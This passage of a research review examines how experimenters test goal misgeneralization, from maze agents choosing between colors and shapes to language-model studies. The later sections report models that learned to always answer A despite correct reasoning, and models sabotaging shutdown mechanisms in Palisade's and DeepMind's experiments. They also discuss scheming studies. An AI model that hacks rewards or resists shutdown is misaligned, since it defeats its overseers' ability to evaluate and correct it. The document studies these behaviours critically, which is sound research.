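Besides moving the coin or the cheese from its usual place, experimenters can separate the features of the object itself. If an agent was always rewarded for reaching a yellow line, the goals "reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" would produce the same behavior throughout training. The experimenters replace the yellow line with two objects, one that is yellow and one that is a line, and record which one the agent reaches. This design is a *forced choice* because no object in the test has both features.

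Developmental psychologists use the same design to study how people extend a new word to other objects. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) describes the standard version. A participant sees an unfamiliar object with a made-up name, then judges which of several other objects has the same name. Each of these objects matches the first in only one respect, such as shape, texture, size or color. The "shape bias" is the proportion of participants who choose the shape match.

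### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it got a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). All the objects were in random places, so the agent could not simply head for a favored location, as it had in the mazes with cheese in the corner. (Whether this counts as misgeneralization depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things.)

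If the 102 runs were independent, the true rate would be between about 82% and 94%, allowing for sampling error. It is less clear what to compare this rate with. Langosco and colleagues excluded runs in which the agent had to pass through the red line to get to the gem. They don't mention excluding runs in which the only route to the line went through the gem, where even an agent heading for the line would have reached the gem first.

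The agent also often couldn't see both objects. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that shrinking the game's image from 512 by 512 pixels to the 64 by 64 that the agent receives made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When visible, the objects were one to four pixels in size. The paper therefore calls the original result "relatively weak".

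Suppose an agent with no preference goes to whichever object it can see, picks at random if it sees both, and is equally likely to come across either if it sees neither. By a rough calculation, it would reach the gem in 65% of runs. An agent that always chose a visible gem would reach it in 80% to 90% of runs, depending on how often both objects are out of view at once. The observed 89% is about what a strong preference would produce, but it should be compared with 65% instead of 50%.

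### The same choice with different random seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the experiment with mazes of 5 by 5 squares and objects in pure colors that stayed visible after shrinking. The mazes had no dead ends, so neither object could block the way to the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents.

The experimenters also measured how often an agent steps on an object by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line ran into an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of runs as a full preference for it. They checked competence by the average length of a run, which was 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random.

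The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several equally competent agents had no preference. When the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of this to how the agent receives colors. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid and get the same reward. On a black background, a green line looks the same as the original line to an agent that uses only the green grid. An agent that uses only the red grid can't see the green line, so it goes for the gem.

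To test this explanation, they trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. Roughly equal numbers of agents preferred each, and many had no strong preference. The agents' preferences between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Agents that favored the green line tended to favor the gem, as one would expect if they could barely see the red line.

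The explanation is incomplete. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape. Another 100 agents were trained on a red line, which appears in only one grid, so they should all have used that grid. But about half preferred a yellow line and the rest a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

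These results cast doubt on the description "it prefers yellow" for the agents in the original maze. Some agents that choose the gem may do so because they cannot see the alternative. Agents trained in the same way may also make different choices. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent.

### Scoring 24 objects

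A single pair of objects can't distinguish between all the descriptions that fit the agent's choice. In May 2026, two researchers published a forced-choice experiment that tested 298 maze agents on many more pairs. The training objects came in 12 combinations of three colors (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Some agents trained on one object, and others on two in sequence. Some training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

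The mazes were 8-by-8 grids, with the agent and the objects in random places. For the tests, the experimenters added a new color, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This gave 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. They ran each agent 100 times on every pair, about 8.2 million runs in all, and recorded whether it reached the first object, the second or neither.

They summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, the rating system used for chess players. Each object X gets a score V(X), and the probability that the agent chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

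P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V(A) − V(B))/400))

A difference of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Adding the same number to every score does not change these odds, so the choices between objects do not determine a zero point. Similarly, behavior does not determine a zero point for Amin and Singh's reward functions.

The experimenters treated "neither", meaning the agent reached no object, as another competitor and set its score to zero, which gave the scores a natural baseline. Suppose an agent reaches A in 60 runs, B in 20 and neither in 20. A beats both B and "neither" by 60 to 20, while B ties with "neither". If the experimenters had recorded only which object won, they could not have distinguished an agent that wants A and mildly wants B from one that wants A and is indifferent to B. On average, most objects scored below zero, so the agents were selective about what they pursued.

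### Do the choices fit together?

Anyone can assign scores to a list of objects. For the scores to mean something, the agent's choices between different pairs must be consistent with one another. The Elo formula requires more than a consistent order, because it also predicts how strong each preference should be. For any three objects A, B and C,

log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C)

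where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose an agent chooses A over B with probability 0.80 and B over C with probability 0.70. The odds are 0.80/0.20 = 4 and 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so the odds of A over C should be 4 × 2.33 = 9.33, which is a probability of 9.33/10.33, or about 0.90. An agent that chose A over C only half the time would contradict the scores. So would one that chose C over A, since its preferences would be circular.

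To test this, the experimenters divided each agent's 276 pairs into four groups, calculated scores from three and predicted the choices in the fourth. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding those where the agent's two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. The predicted and observed probabilities differed by about nine percentage points on average.

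The second figure is the better test of the formula, because the first would count the agent as successful whether it chose A over C with probability 0.60 or 0.99, although the formula predicts 0.90. The held-out pairs were new combinations of familiar objects. Each object appeared in 23 pairs, about 17 of which were used to set its score, so the result shows that the agent treats an object similarly whatever it is paired with.

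A consistent agent could fail this test because it sometimes touches objects by accident. Suppose, as in the smaller mazes, an agent steps on the wrong object 20% of the time even when it always prefers the other one. It would choose A over B, and B over C, with probability 0.80 each. The formula would then predict 0.94 for A over C, but the actual probability could not exceed 0.80. Measuring how often the agent touches an invisible object would show how much of the remaining error comes from collisions.

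A ranking of features that predicts an agent's new choices is stronger evidence about what the agent pursues than a single run in which it went the wrong way, because it is easy to find a goal that fits one run. Scores calculated from some pairs of features can be wrong about the other pairs, so they meet Dennett's predictive condition if they correctly predict the agent's choices on those pairs.

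The scores also let the experimenters describe the agent's goal as a graded preference over objects. A description such as "its goal is to reach crosses" doesn't specify what the agent will do when there is no cross, or whether it prefers a blue cross to a green one. The experimenters then try to break the preference over objects down into preferences over features by averaging the scores of all the objects that share a feature, such as every red object or every cross.

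Feature values describe the agents' choices well, though not perfectly. On a measure of prediction error where zero is a perfect match, guessing equal probabilities for every outcome scored 0.368. Fitting a separate value for each agent's 24 objects reduced the error to 0.092. Fitting only 10 feature values for each agent and adding them up reduced it to 0.125, achieving 88% of the improvement with fewer than half as many numbers. Some of the difference between the two fits may come from combinations of features, for instance if color affects an agent's choices only when the shape is familiar.

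### Shape, color and what came first

On average, the agents preferred objects that matched the training object's shape over objects that matched its color. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. The average therefore combines features of very different strength, with the cross much stronger than the rest. Black had the least influence of any color, and agents trained on black objects generalized by shape.

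Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. The experimenters checked for this carryover by comparing agents whose training differed only in whether a given feature appeared in the first stage.

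When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. Training on a red diamond and then on a red cross strengthened the preference for red, but left a much weaker preference for crosses than training on the red cross alone. The order of training could therefore change which feature the agent preferred. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

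These results make it harder to infer the current reward from an agent's behavior. An observer who knew only the last training task would have no reason to test the second-stage agent with blue diamonds. The agent could earn full reward on red crosses while still having earlier preferences that its current training neither rewards nor punishes.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

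The experimenters also tried to predict an agent's preferences without watching it choose. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with a list of 10 numbers, one for each feature, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

In the model, an object's value v is the sum of the values of its color and its shape. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent goes to it with probability e^v / (1 + e^v). Training on an object raises its value in small steps until v reaches a ceiling, which the experimenters estimated at about 1.43. A table of similarities between features determines how the increase is divided. The experimenters estimated this table from the agents' choices. A feature with a high similarity to itself gains value quickly and is called *salient*. Training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another,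 depending on the similarity between them.

If g is the training object and f is any feature, training to the ceiling changes the value of f by

change in f = (1.43 − current value of g) × similarity(f, g) / similarity(g, g)

where the similarity of two objects is the sum of the similarities between their features. The first factor is how much the agent still has to learn about the object, and the second is the share of this that goes to f.

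For a red cross, the fitted similarities are 4.52 for red with itself, 8.88 for cross with itself and −0.41 between the two. The total is 4.52 + 8.88 − 0.41 − 0.41 = 12.57. The cross shape gets (8.88 − 0.41)/12.57, or 67% of the increase, and red gets 33%. For a red diamond, the same calculation gives 56% to red and 44% to the diamond shape. Each of the two agents trained on these objects preferred the feature with the larger share.

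The table continues the calculation through a second stage. For simplicity, it starts every feature at zero, whereas the experimenters' fitted model starts them slightly below zero.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

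After the first stage, the red cross already has a value of 0.60 because the agent values red. Only 0.83 remains to be learned, so the cross shape gains much less value than it would have if the agent had trained on the red cross from the start. The value of red rises further, and the value of the diamond hardly changes because no diamond appears in the second stage. One simple rule reproduces how old preferences persist, shared features gain value and new features are learned more weakly.

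The model uses 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents. It identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases when the experimenters counted all runs, and in 79.0% when they left out runs that reached neither object. In a demanding test, they estimated the parameters only from agents with one training stage, and the model still predicted the two-stage agents much better than equal guesses did.

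There is weaker evidence that the model captures the effect of training order. A version that treated both stages as simultaneous scored 78.6%, close to the model's 79.0%, while a version that used only the last stage scored 71.7%. The objects an agent trained on clearly affect its later choices, but the order in which it trained on them matters less, at least across this set of agents.

### Wanting an object or noticing it

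An agent may choose crosses because it prefers them or because they are easier to pick out. The scores do not distinguish between these explanations. In the 298-agent experiment, black objects were the same color as the maze walls, so an agent that passes a black ring may not be seeking it, or may be failing to distinguish it from a wall.

Image classifiers can rank features consistently without pursuing a goal. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which color, shape and other features predicted the correct label equally well, then tested them on pictures where the features disagreed. For simple geometric figures, three kinds of network all relied mainly on color, and the order of preference was largely the same across 10 random starts. When color was left out, the networks relied on size instead. These networks only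 label pictures, so their "preferences" are about which evidence they use to choose a label.

A classifier's ranking of features may reflect how easy each one is to extract from the image. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that even before training, color was the easiest feature to read from a network's activity, followed by shape and then texture. When two features predicted the label equally well, the trained network favored the one that had been easier to read before training. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how well it indicates the right output, from its *availability*, the factors that make a model use it more than the statistics alone would justify.

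An experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows that availability can change what a maze agent pursues. Their agent got a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which lay on a dish in most training levels. It received the maze as a stack of yes-or-no grids, including one that marked the cheese and one or more identical copies of a grid that marked the dish. The experimenters varied the number of copies. With a single copy, ordinary training mostly produced agents that went for the cheese when it was not on the dish, even if few training levels had separated the two. With more copies, agents were much more likely to go for the dish, although the extra copies added no information and the reward was the same.

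More training could partly overcome this. When 0.1% of the levels separated the cheese from the dish, agents given six copies of the dish's grid gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With fewer separating levels, 1.5 billion steps still didn't match what other training methods achieved in 200 million.

The dish experiment suggests that salience and wanting can both help explain an agent's behavior. Salience during training may explain how the agent came to pursue the dish, and the agent may then pursue it competently. The two explanations compete when salience affects the choice itself, as when an agent uses only the green grid and so cannot see the red line. That agent has not rejected the red line, and making the line visible could change its choice.

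Experimenters could check whether an agent prefers one object or just notices it more easily by testing each object alone, at various distances and sizes. If the agent reliably goes to a lone black ring but passes it by when a red cross is present, poor visibility probably doesn't explain the choice. They could also make the less preferred object larger or brighter while keeping its shape and color. If the agent's preference then reversed, it would look more like a difference in what the agent notices. The "neither" outcome helps less, because the score for an object is about as low as the score for reaching nothing whether the agent can't see the object or doesn't want it.

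High scores can also be misleading. Some of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on red lines chose the red line over a blue or green one in more than 80% of runs, although accidental contact with the other line should have kept them to 80% at most. The experimenters suggest that these agents may have perceived the blue and green lines as walls. If so, the agents were avoiding the other line as well as heading for the red one, and a score based on wins and losses would count both as preference.

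### Other networks, other tasks and other seeds

The feature that agents prefer varies between experiments. Langosco and colleagues' agent favored color, while the 298 agents generally favored shape. One likely reason is that the first agent saw objects only a few pixels in size, too small to show much shape, whereas objects in the later experiment were 16 by 16 pixels. The preference also depends on the network. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a trained image classifier, given a choice between a match in shape and a match in color, chose shape 68% of the time on one set of pictures and 97% on another. The later maze agents showed the same preference for shape, but the classifiers that relied on color did not.

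All 298 agents used the same type of network and learning algorithm, and all navigated mazes toward simple objects. Their ranking of features therefore shows what agents tend to learn in this setup, and it doesn't establish that trained agents generally care about shape more than color. The scoring method may transfer better than the ranking, since it can be used wherever an agent repeatedly chooses between two outcomes.

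The experimenters trained only one agent for each training history, with a single random seed. They argue that the many related histories partly make up for this, because each feature appears in many combinations. This is reasonable for averages, such as the greater influence of shape, but less convincing for individual agents, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found opposite preferences in agents that differed only in their seed. Training 20 agents, for example, on a red diamond and then a red cross would show how much their preferences vary by chance, which limits how accurately any model could predict them from the training history.

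## Experiments with language models

The maze agents learned what to pursue from rewards alone. A language model also receives written instructions, so a goal that appears in its behavior may come from its training, its prompt or both. If an experimenter tells a model to win at all costs and then sees it cheat, the cheating may show only that the model follows instructions. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) states more generally that a behavior is not evidence of a further goal belonging to the model itself when the objectives in its training, prompt or surrounding software already explain that behavior. In goal misgeneralization, the unintended goal is supposed to come from training, so the prompt is the main alternative explanation to rule out.

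A language model can also describe its goals, but training shapes that description along with the model's other outputs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that no training based only on feedback about an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. An agent that says whatever its evaluators would judge true can earn the same reward as one that reports its beliefs. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely, but developers still need other evidence about a model to check what it says about its goals.

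Changing the prompt can also switch the same model from one learned behavior to a very different one, and an observer may wrongly conclude that the switch has revealed a goal.

### When the correct answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) adapted the CoinRun design to school mathematics. They turned word problems into multiple-choice questions with four options. In one version of the training set, the correct option was always A, just as the coin was always at the end of the level. In the other, they shuffled the options for the same questions. Every reward was correct in both versions, but in the first, a model could earn the same reward by solving the problem or by always choosing A.

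The experimenters used reinforcement learning to train ten models on 1,266 questions, with up to three random seeds per model. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. The reward depended on the chosen option and the format of the answer, but not on the quality of the reasoning. The experimenters then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

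After training on shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered about 67% of the test questions correctly and chose A on 33% of them. After training with the correct answer always at A, it answered 26% correctly and chose A on 99%. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. The larger Qwen models received the same biased training but kept high accuracy, so the training data alone did not determine which policy a model learned.

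Llama seems to have still been able to do arithmetic after its accuracy dropped. It chose A 94% of the time, so if a quarter of the correct answers were at A, it could be right on at most 25% + 6% = 31% of the questions. Llama reached that maximum, so it was apparently right almost every time it chose another answer.

The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence of competence. In one problem about the prices of juice boxes, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a difference of $2 (option D) but chose option A ($3). Mishra and colleagues call this *reasoning-answer decoupling* and measured it in two ways. A program checked whether the final number in the reasoning was correct, and another language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table gives the percentage of test answers with correct reasoning but a wrong choice.

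| Model | Program, shuffled training | Program, always-A training | Judge, shuffled training | Judge, always-A training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.5 | 4.9 | 21.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 | 28.6 | 11.4 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 19.3 | 5.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 29.1 |

The two measures give different rates of decoupling, and the model with the highest rate differs between them. But both show a large increase for Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1-8B, so decoupling does seem to occur.

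A model that writes out the correct calculation can do the calculation, whatever made it choose A afterwards. Its written reasoning is therefore better evidence for the capability condition of Shah and colleagues than most of the game experiments provide. Researchers dispute whether such reasoning reveals how a model reached its answer, but this matters less here because the reasoning is used as evidence of ability, not motive.

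Mishra and colleagues also tested whether the habit of choosing A extended beyond mathematics. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered A 77% of the time after biased training and 27% of the time after shuffled training. They then asked the models to choose between a career earning money by killing people and one earning it through honest work. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 runs when it was option A, but never when it was option B. If killing had appeared only as option A, an observer might have concluded that arithmetic training had given the model violent aims. The career test used a single question, and most of the larger models hardly ever chose the harmful option in either position.

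The supposed goal "choose A" predicts the biased models' answers well, but it barely differs from the rule "write A". Bennett's condition was that a goal must unite varied means, and here a single output achieves the goal. The tests also don't show whether the models favor the letter A or the first option on the list. Listing the options from D to A would distinguish the two. If the models still gave the option they favor when asked to answer in words instead of a letter, that would be better evidence of a goal.

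Another 200 steps of training on shuffled options reversed the tendency to choose A in some models but not in others. Two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the non-mathematical questions. Mishra and colleagues warn that a model may look repaired on the questions used to retrain it but keep the old tendency on other questions.

### Identical questions under two labels

In most misgeneralization experiments, the test differs from training in a way that could make the task harder. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* by using the same multiple-choice questions in training and testing. They changed only the label in front of each question, which was either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B".

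The experimenters first trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate 1,500 sample answers by two characters. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while "Bob" does the reverse. Each reply begins with the character's name, so they could see which behavior was active. After this stage, the model replied as each character about half the time.

Next, they trained the model by reinforcement learning on 480 questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. Averaged over five random seeds, accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to zero. The model now replied as Alice almost every time. When they trained on label B instead, they got the opposite result.

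Asking the same questions under both labels controls for competence. The model refuses questions under label B that it can answer under label A, so neither their difficulty nor their subject explains the failure. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent may fail to recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place. The accuracy of 0.63 is also close to the original model's 0.65, so the model kept most of its knowledge. A model that had lost its knowledge and was guessing among four options would score about 0.25, not zero.

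Barzdukas and colleagues explain the result by treating the model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies:

π_w(y | x) = Σ_i w_i π_i(y | x), with w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ_j e^(η_j)

Here x is the prompt, y the reply, w_i the weight of policy i, and η_i the adjustable number that sets this weight. If r_i is the average reward of policy i in training and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture, following the gradient of the reward changes η_i at the rate

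w_i (r_i − r̄)

Policies that do better than average gain weight, and those that do worse lose it. Suppose Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5, and each is right 60% of the time when answering. Under label A, Alice scores 0.6 and Bob scores 0, so the average is 0.3. Alice's weight then rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and Bob's falls at the same rate. By the end, accuracy has risen from 0.3 to 0.6 under label A and fallen from 0.3 to 0 under label B, although each character is still right 60% of the time when answering.

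Preliminary runs matched this, with accuracy under label A rising from 0.30 to 0.60. The main results start at 0.40 because the experimenters always took the model's most probable output, which exaggerated small imbalances between the characters.

The experimenters built the refusals into the sample answers, so the result shows that reinforcement learning can select among behaviors a model already has, not that a model would develop refusals by itself. The mixture also contained no policy that answered under both labels, though a developer would presumably want one. In CoinRun, by contrast, training could have produced an agent that pursued the coin.

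Adding a third character, "Carol", who answers under both labels, would bring the design closer to goal misgeneralization. Carol and Alice would earn the same reward under label A. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two policies tie for the highest reward, the one with more initial weight extends its lead, as long as some other policy earns less. If Alice starts at 0.4 and Carol and Bob at 0.3 each, the average reward is 0.42. Alice's weight η rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.072, and Carol's at 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.054. Alice's lead over Carol would grow because of the model's initial weights, even though both characters earn the same reward.

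Even then, the result might show a context-triggered policy rather than a goal. The rule "answer under label A, refuse under label B" fully describes Alice's behavior, and refusing takes only one short reply. If the model had the goal of avoiding B questions, it should also avoid them when that takes more effort. An experimenter could test this by letting the model choose which questions come next, or by requiring it to take several steps before it can refuse.

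In one variation, each character gives the letter after the correct one instead of refusing, so a model has to know the correct answer to give the intended wrong one. A score well below chance would therefore be evidence of skill, as with the agent that followed the anti-expert to the wrong spheres. Training under one label again reduced accuracy under the other, though not to zero, because the small model didn't know all the answers.

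In another version, the labels were years, and each built-in policy answered questions labeled up to its cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Training on questions labeled 2025 and then on questions labeled 2026 moved the model to the policy with the matching cutoff each time. Accuracy on questions labeled 2027 stayed at zero. An observer who tested only the years already used in training would have seen steady improvement.

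### How much of its ability does a model use?

Everitt and colleagues' goal-directedness score measures how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal given in the prompt, so calculating it requires predicting how well the model could do. In their two-block tower task, the model chooses from three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and a measurement of a block's height is typically off by 10%.

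To make this prediction, the experimenters recorded the model's errors when its only task was to measure a block. They then simulated choices with errors drawn from that record. For example, if the blocks are 7, 8 and 9 centimeters high and the errors are +0.9, −0.4 and +0.1, the model's measurements would be 7.9, 7.6 and 9.1, and it would build a tower of 16 centimeters instead of 17. The predicted score is the average over 10,000 such simulations.

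Three other tasks asked for two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, the model only had to name the arrangement. In the second, it also had to build the towers while the environment randomly changed a fifth of the model's actions and sometimes inserted irrelevant text. The third added the noisy measurements. Everitt and colleagues ran each model 30 times on each task for each number of blocks.

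Most models fell short of their predicted scores, especially when they had to gather information. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a property of the models and not just of one task.

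Long prompts can also impair a model's performance, so the experimenters gave the Gemini models the parts of a task one at a time in one long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when given the whole task at once, so length did not fully explain their lower performance on the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its score, but not to the predicted level.

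The method assumes that a model makes a full effort on the short tasks. If it doesn't, the experimenters will underestimate its ability and overestimate how much of that ability it uses. More important for misgeneralization, the score measures only how well the model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly, and such aims would compete with careful measuring. A low score is consistent with such a competing goal but does not identify it. An experimenter could test for a goal of brevity by letting one request return ten measurements. A model that took too few measurements only to save words should then build better towers.

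### Comparing behavior with an internal map

A model may also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate this explanation from a lack of goal-directedness by examining the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, which they had navigate text grids. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from no walls to a full maze. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping its start and goal, did not significantly change performance, so the model was not simply favoring one direction.

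They then trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of cells correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but often got the walls wrong. They compared the model's moves with the best moves on this reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

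This is suggestive, but some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance, particularly in grids with few walls, where two of the four moves are often equally good. The figure ranged from 88% in nearly open grids to 37% in full mazes. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall, since about 87% of them were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the reconstructed map. Some of the gap may come from the probe, which had to pick a single square for an agent or goal that the model located only roughly.

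To test whether the model used this information, the experimenters replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The model's choices changed only when they did this in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probe had decoded the map had no effect. The evidence therefore shows that information about the goal's location is present, but not that the model bases its choices on the particular map the probe recovered. It also can't show that the goal came from training, because the prompt specified where to go.

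### Shutdown resistance and a better control

Experiments on shutdown show how a control can weaken the evidence that a model has a goal. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI systems, gave models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Many people saw this as a sign of a drive to survive.

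A team at Google DeepMind rebuilt the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and noticed that the shutdown also prevented the model from finishing its assigned math problems. The goals "stay running" and "finish the math problems" would therefore lead to the same behavior. The team varied the situation and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Situation | If the goal is to survive | If the goal is to do what the user asked | Complied at once |
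|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task | resist | probably resist | 7% |
| The instructions also say to allow shutdown | resist | unclear | 84% |
| The instructions rank shutdown above the task | resist | comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | resist more | comply | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | resist | comply | 100% |

The measure was strict, so not all of the 93% of runs that failed it in the first row were sabotage. In many of them, the model tried to submit its answers early or save its work. With 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in the last three rows is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of those three versions.

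The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. Gemini's written reasoning supported this conclusion. In 89% of the cases where the model had been told to allow shutdown but didn't comply at once, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

The last row of the table is the most useful control because moving the shutdown to the end removes its conflict with the task without adding an instruction about priorities. Ranking shutdown above the task, by contrast, could hide a weak survival drive by overriding it with a strong instruction. Like moving the coin in CoinRun, moving the shutdown makes the two goals, finishing the task and surviving, predict different behavior. It still can't exclude a preference for survival that is weaker than the tendency to obey a plain request, and the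 DeepMind team did not claim to exclude one.

The original experimenters had not claimed to find a survival drive. One of them later wrote that both teams attributed much of the behavior to something like a drive to complete tasks. The researcher also reported that the instruction giving shutdown priority did not eliminate resistance in every model. Palisade's own clarified instructions had also left some resistance, and the DeepMind team confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own. The control weakened a popular interpretation of the experiment, but the models did resist shutdown.

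Some critics thought the distinction mattered less than it seemed, because a model that resists shutdown whenever shutdown would prevent it from finishing its work may do so for almost any task, even with no fixed desire to survive. This is a reasonable safety concern, but such resistance is a means to whatever goal the user has set. To show a misgeneralized goal, an experimenter would need resistance that can be explained by training but not by the prompt. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which adds shutdown requests to software engineering tasks, has the same limitation. It tests resistance in pursuit of goals given in the prompt, and recommends further tests on models that researchers have deliberately trained to be misaligned.

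### Prompts as cues

The shutdown case resembles a problem in earlier research on whether apes could learn language. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares that research with studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herb Terrace raised a chimpanzee called Nim, who seemed to produce sentences in sign language. When Terrace systematically reviewed the recordings, he found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim with the right signs. In his longest "sentence", of 16 signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange.

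Terrace considered a more mundane explanation, that signing almost anything for long enough brought a reward, and checked it against all the data instead of only the best examples. Summerfield and colleagues argue that many scheming studies omit this step. When a prompt tells a model to achieve its goal at all costs and offers a harmful way to do it, the mundane explanation is that models follow instructions. They suggest testing how models handle conflicting instructions in a harmless scenario. A model told to recommend one dessert but informed that another is better might be inconsistent in just the same way as a model told both to finish a task and to shut down.

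They also compare a language model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals little about how the actor behaves offstage. The comparison fits Alice and Bob well because the experimenters wrote both roles. It fits the answer-position models less well because they learned their habit in training and showed it on questions that gave them no role to play.

The analogy with apes is weaker for the original game experiments because no prompt could suggest the answer to the agent. Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI systems, unlike apes, improve so quickly that running every control might delay important results. But an experimenter can run the same model thousands of times under nearly identical conditions, which nobody could do with Nim.

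*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, recommends writing down two to five rival explanations for a behavior, such as instruction-following, role-play, confusion or loss of capability, and testing each one. *Propensity Inference* (2026) applies a similar idea on a larger scale by varying twelve features of a model's situation and estimating how each affects unauthorized behavior. Threats to the model and conflicts between goals both made this behavior more common. The effect of threats suggests that wanting to finish a task may not explain every case, although a threat in a prompt can also cue the model to role-play.

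## Whether "misgeneralization" assumes that the designer's goal is the natural one

Once experimenters have ruled out the other explanations, they can say which goal an agent pursued in the test. If they add that the agent *mis*generalized, they imply that it should have pursued a different goal. Some critics object that the training gave the agent no reason to prefer the goal its designers intended.

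### The argument against the prefix

In the corridor where the coin always lay in cell 7, the argument runs as follows.

1. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit everything that happened in training.
2. They differ only in situations that the training left out, so the training data give no reason to prefer one to the other.
3. An agent that walks to the end when the coin is elsewhere has therefore made no mistake about the data.
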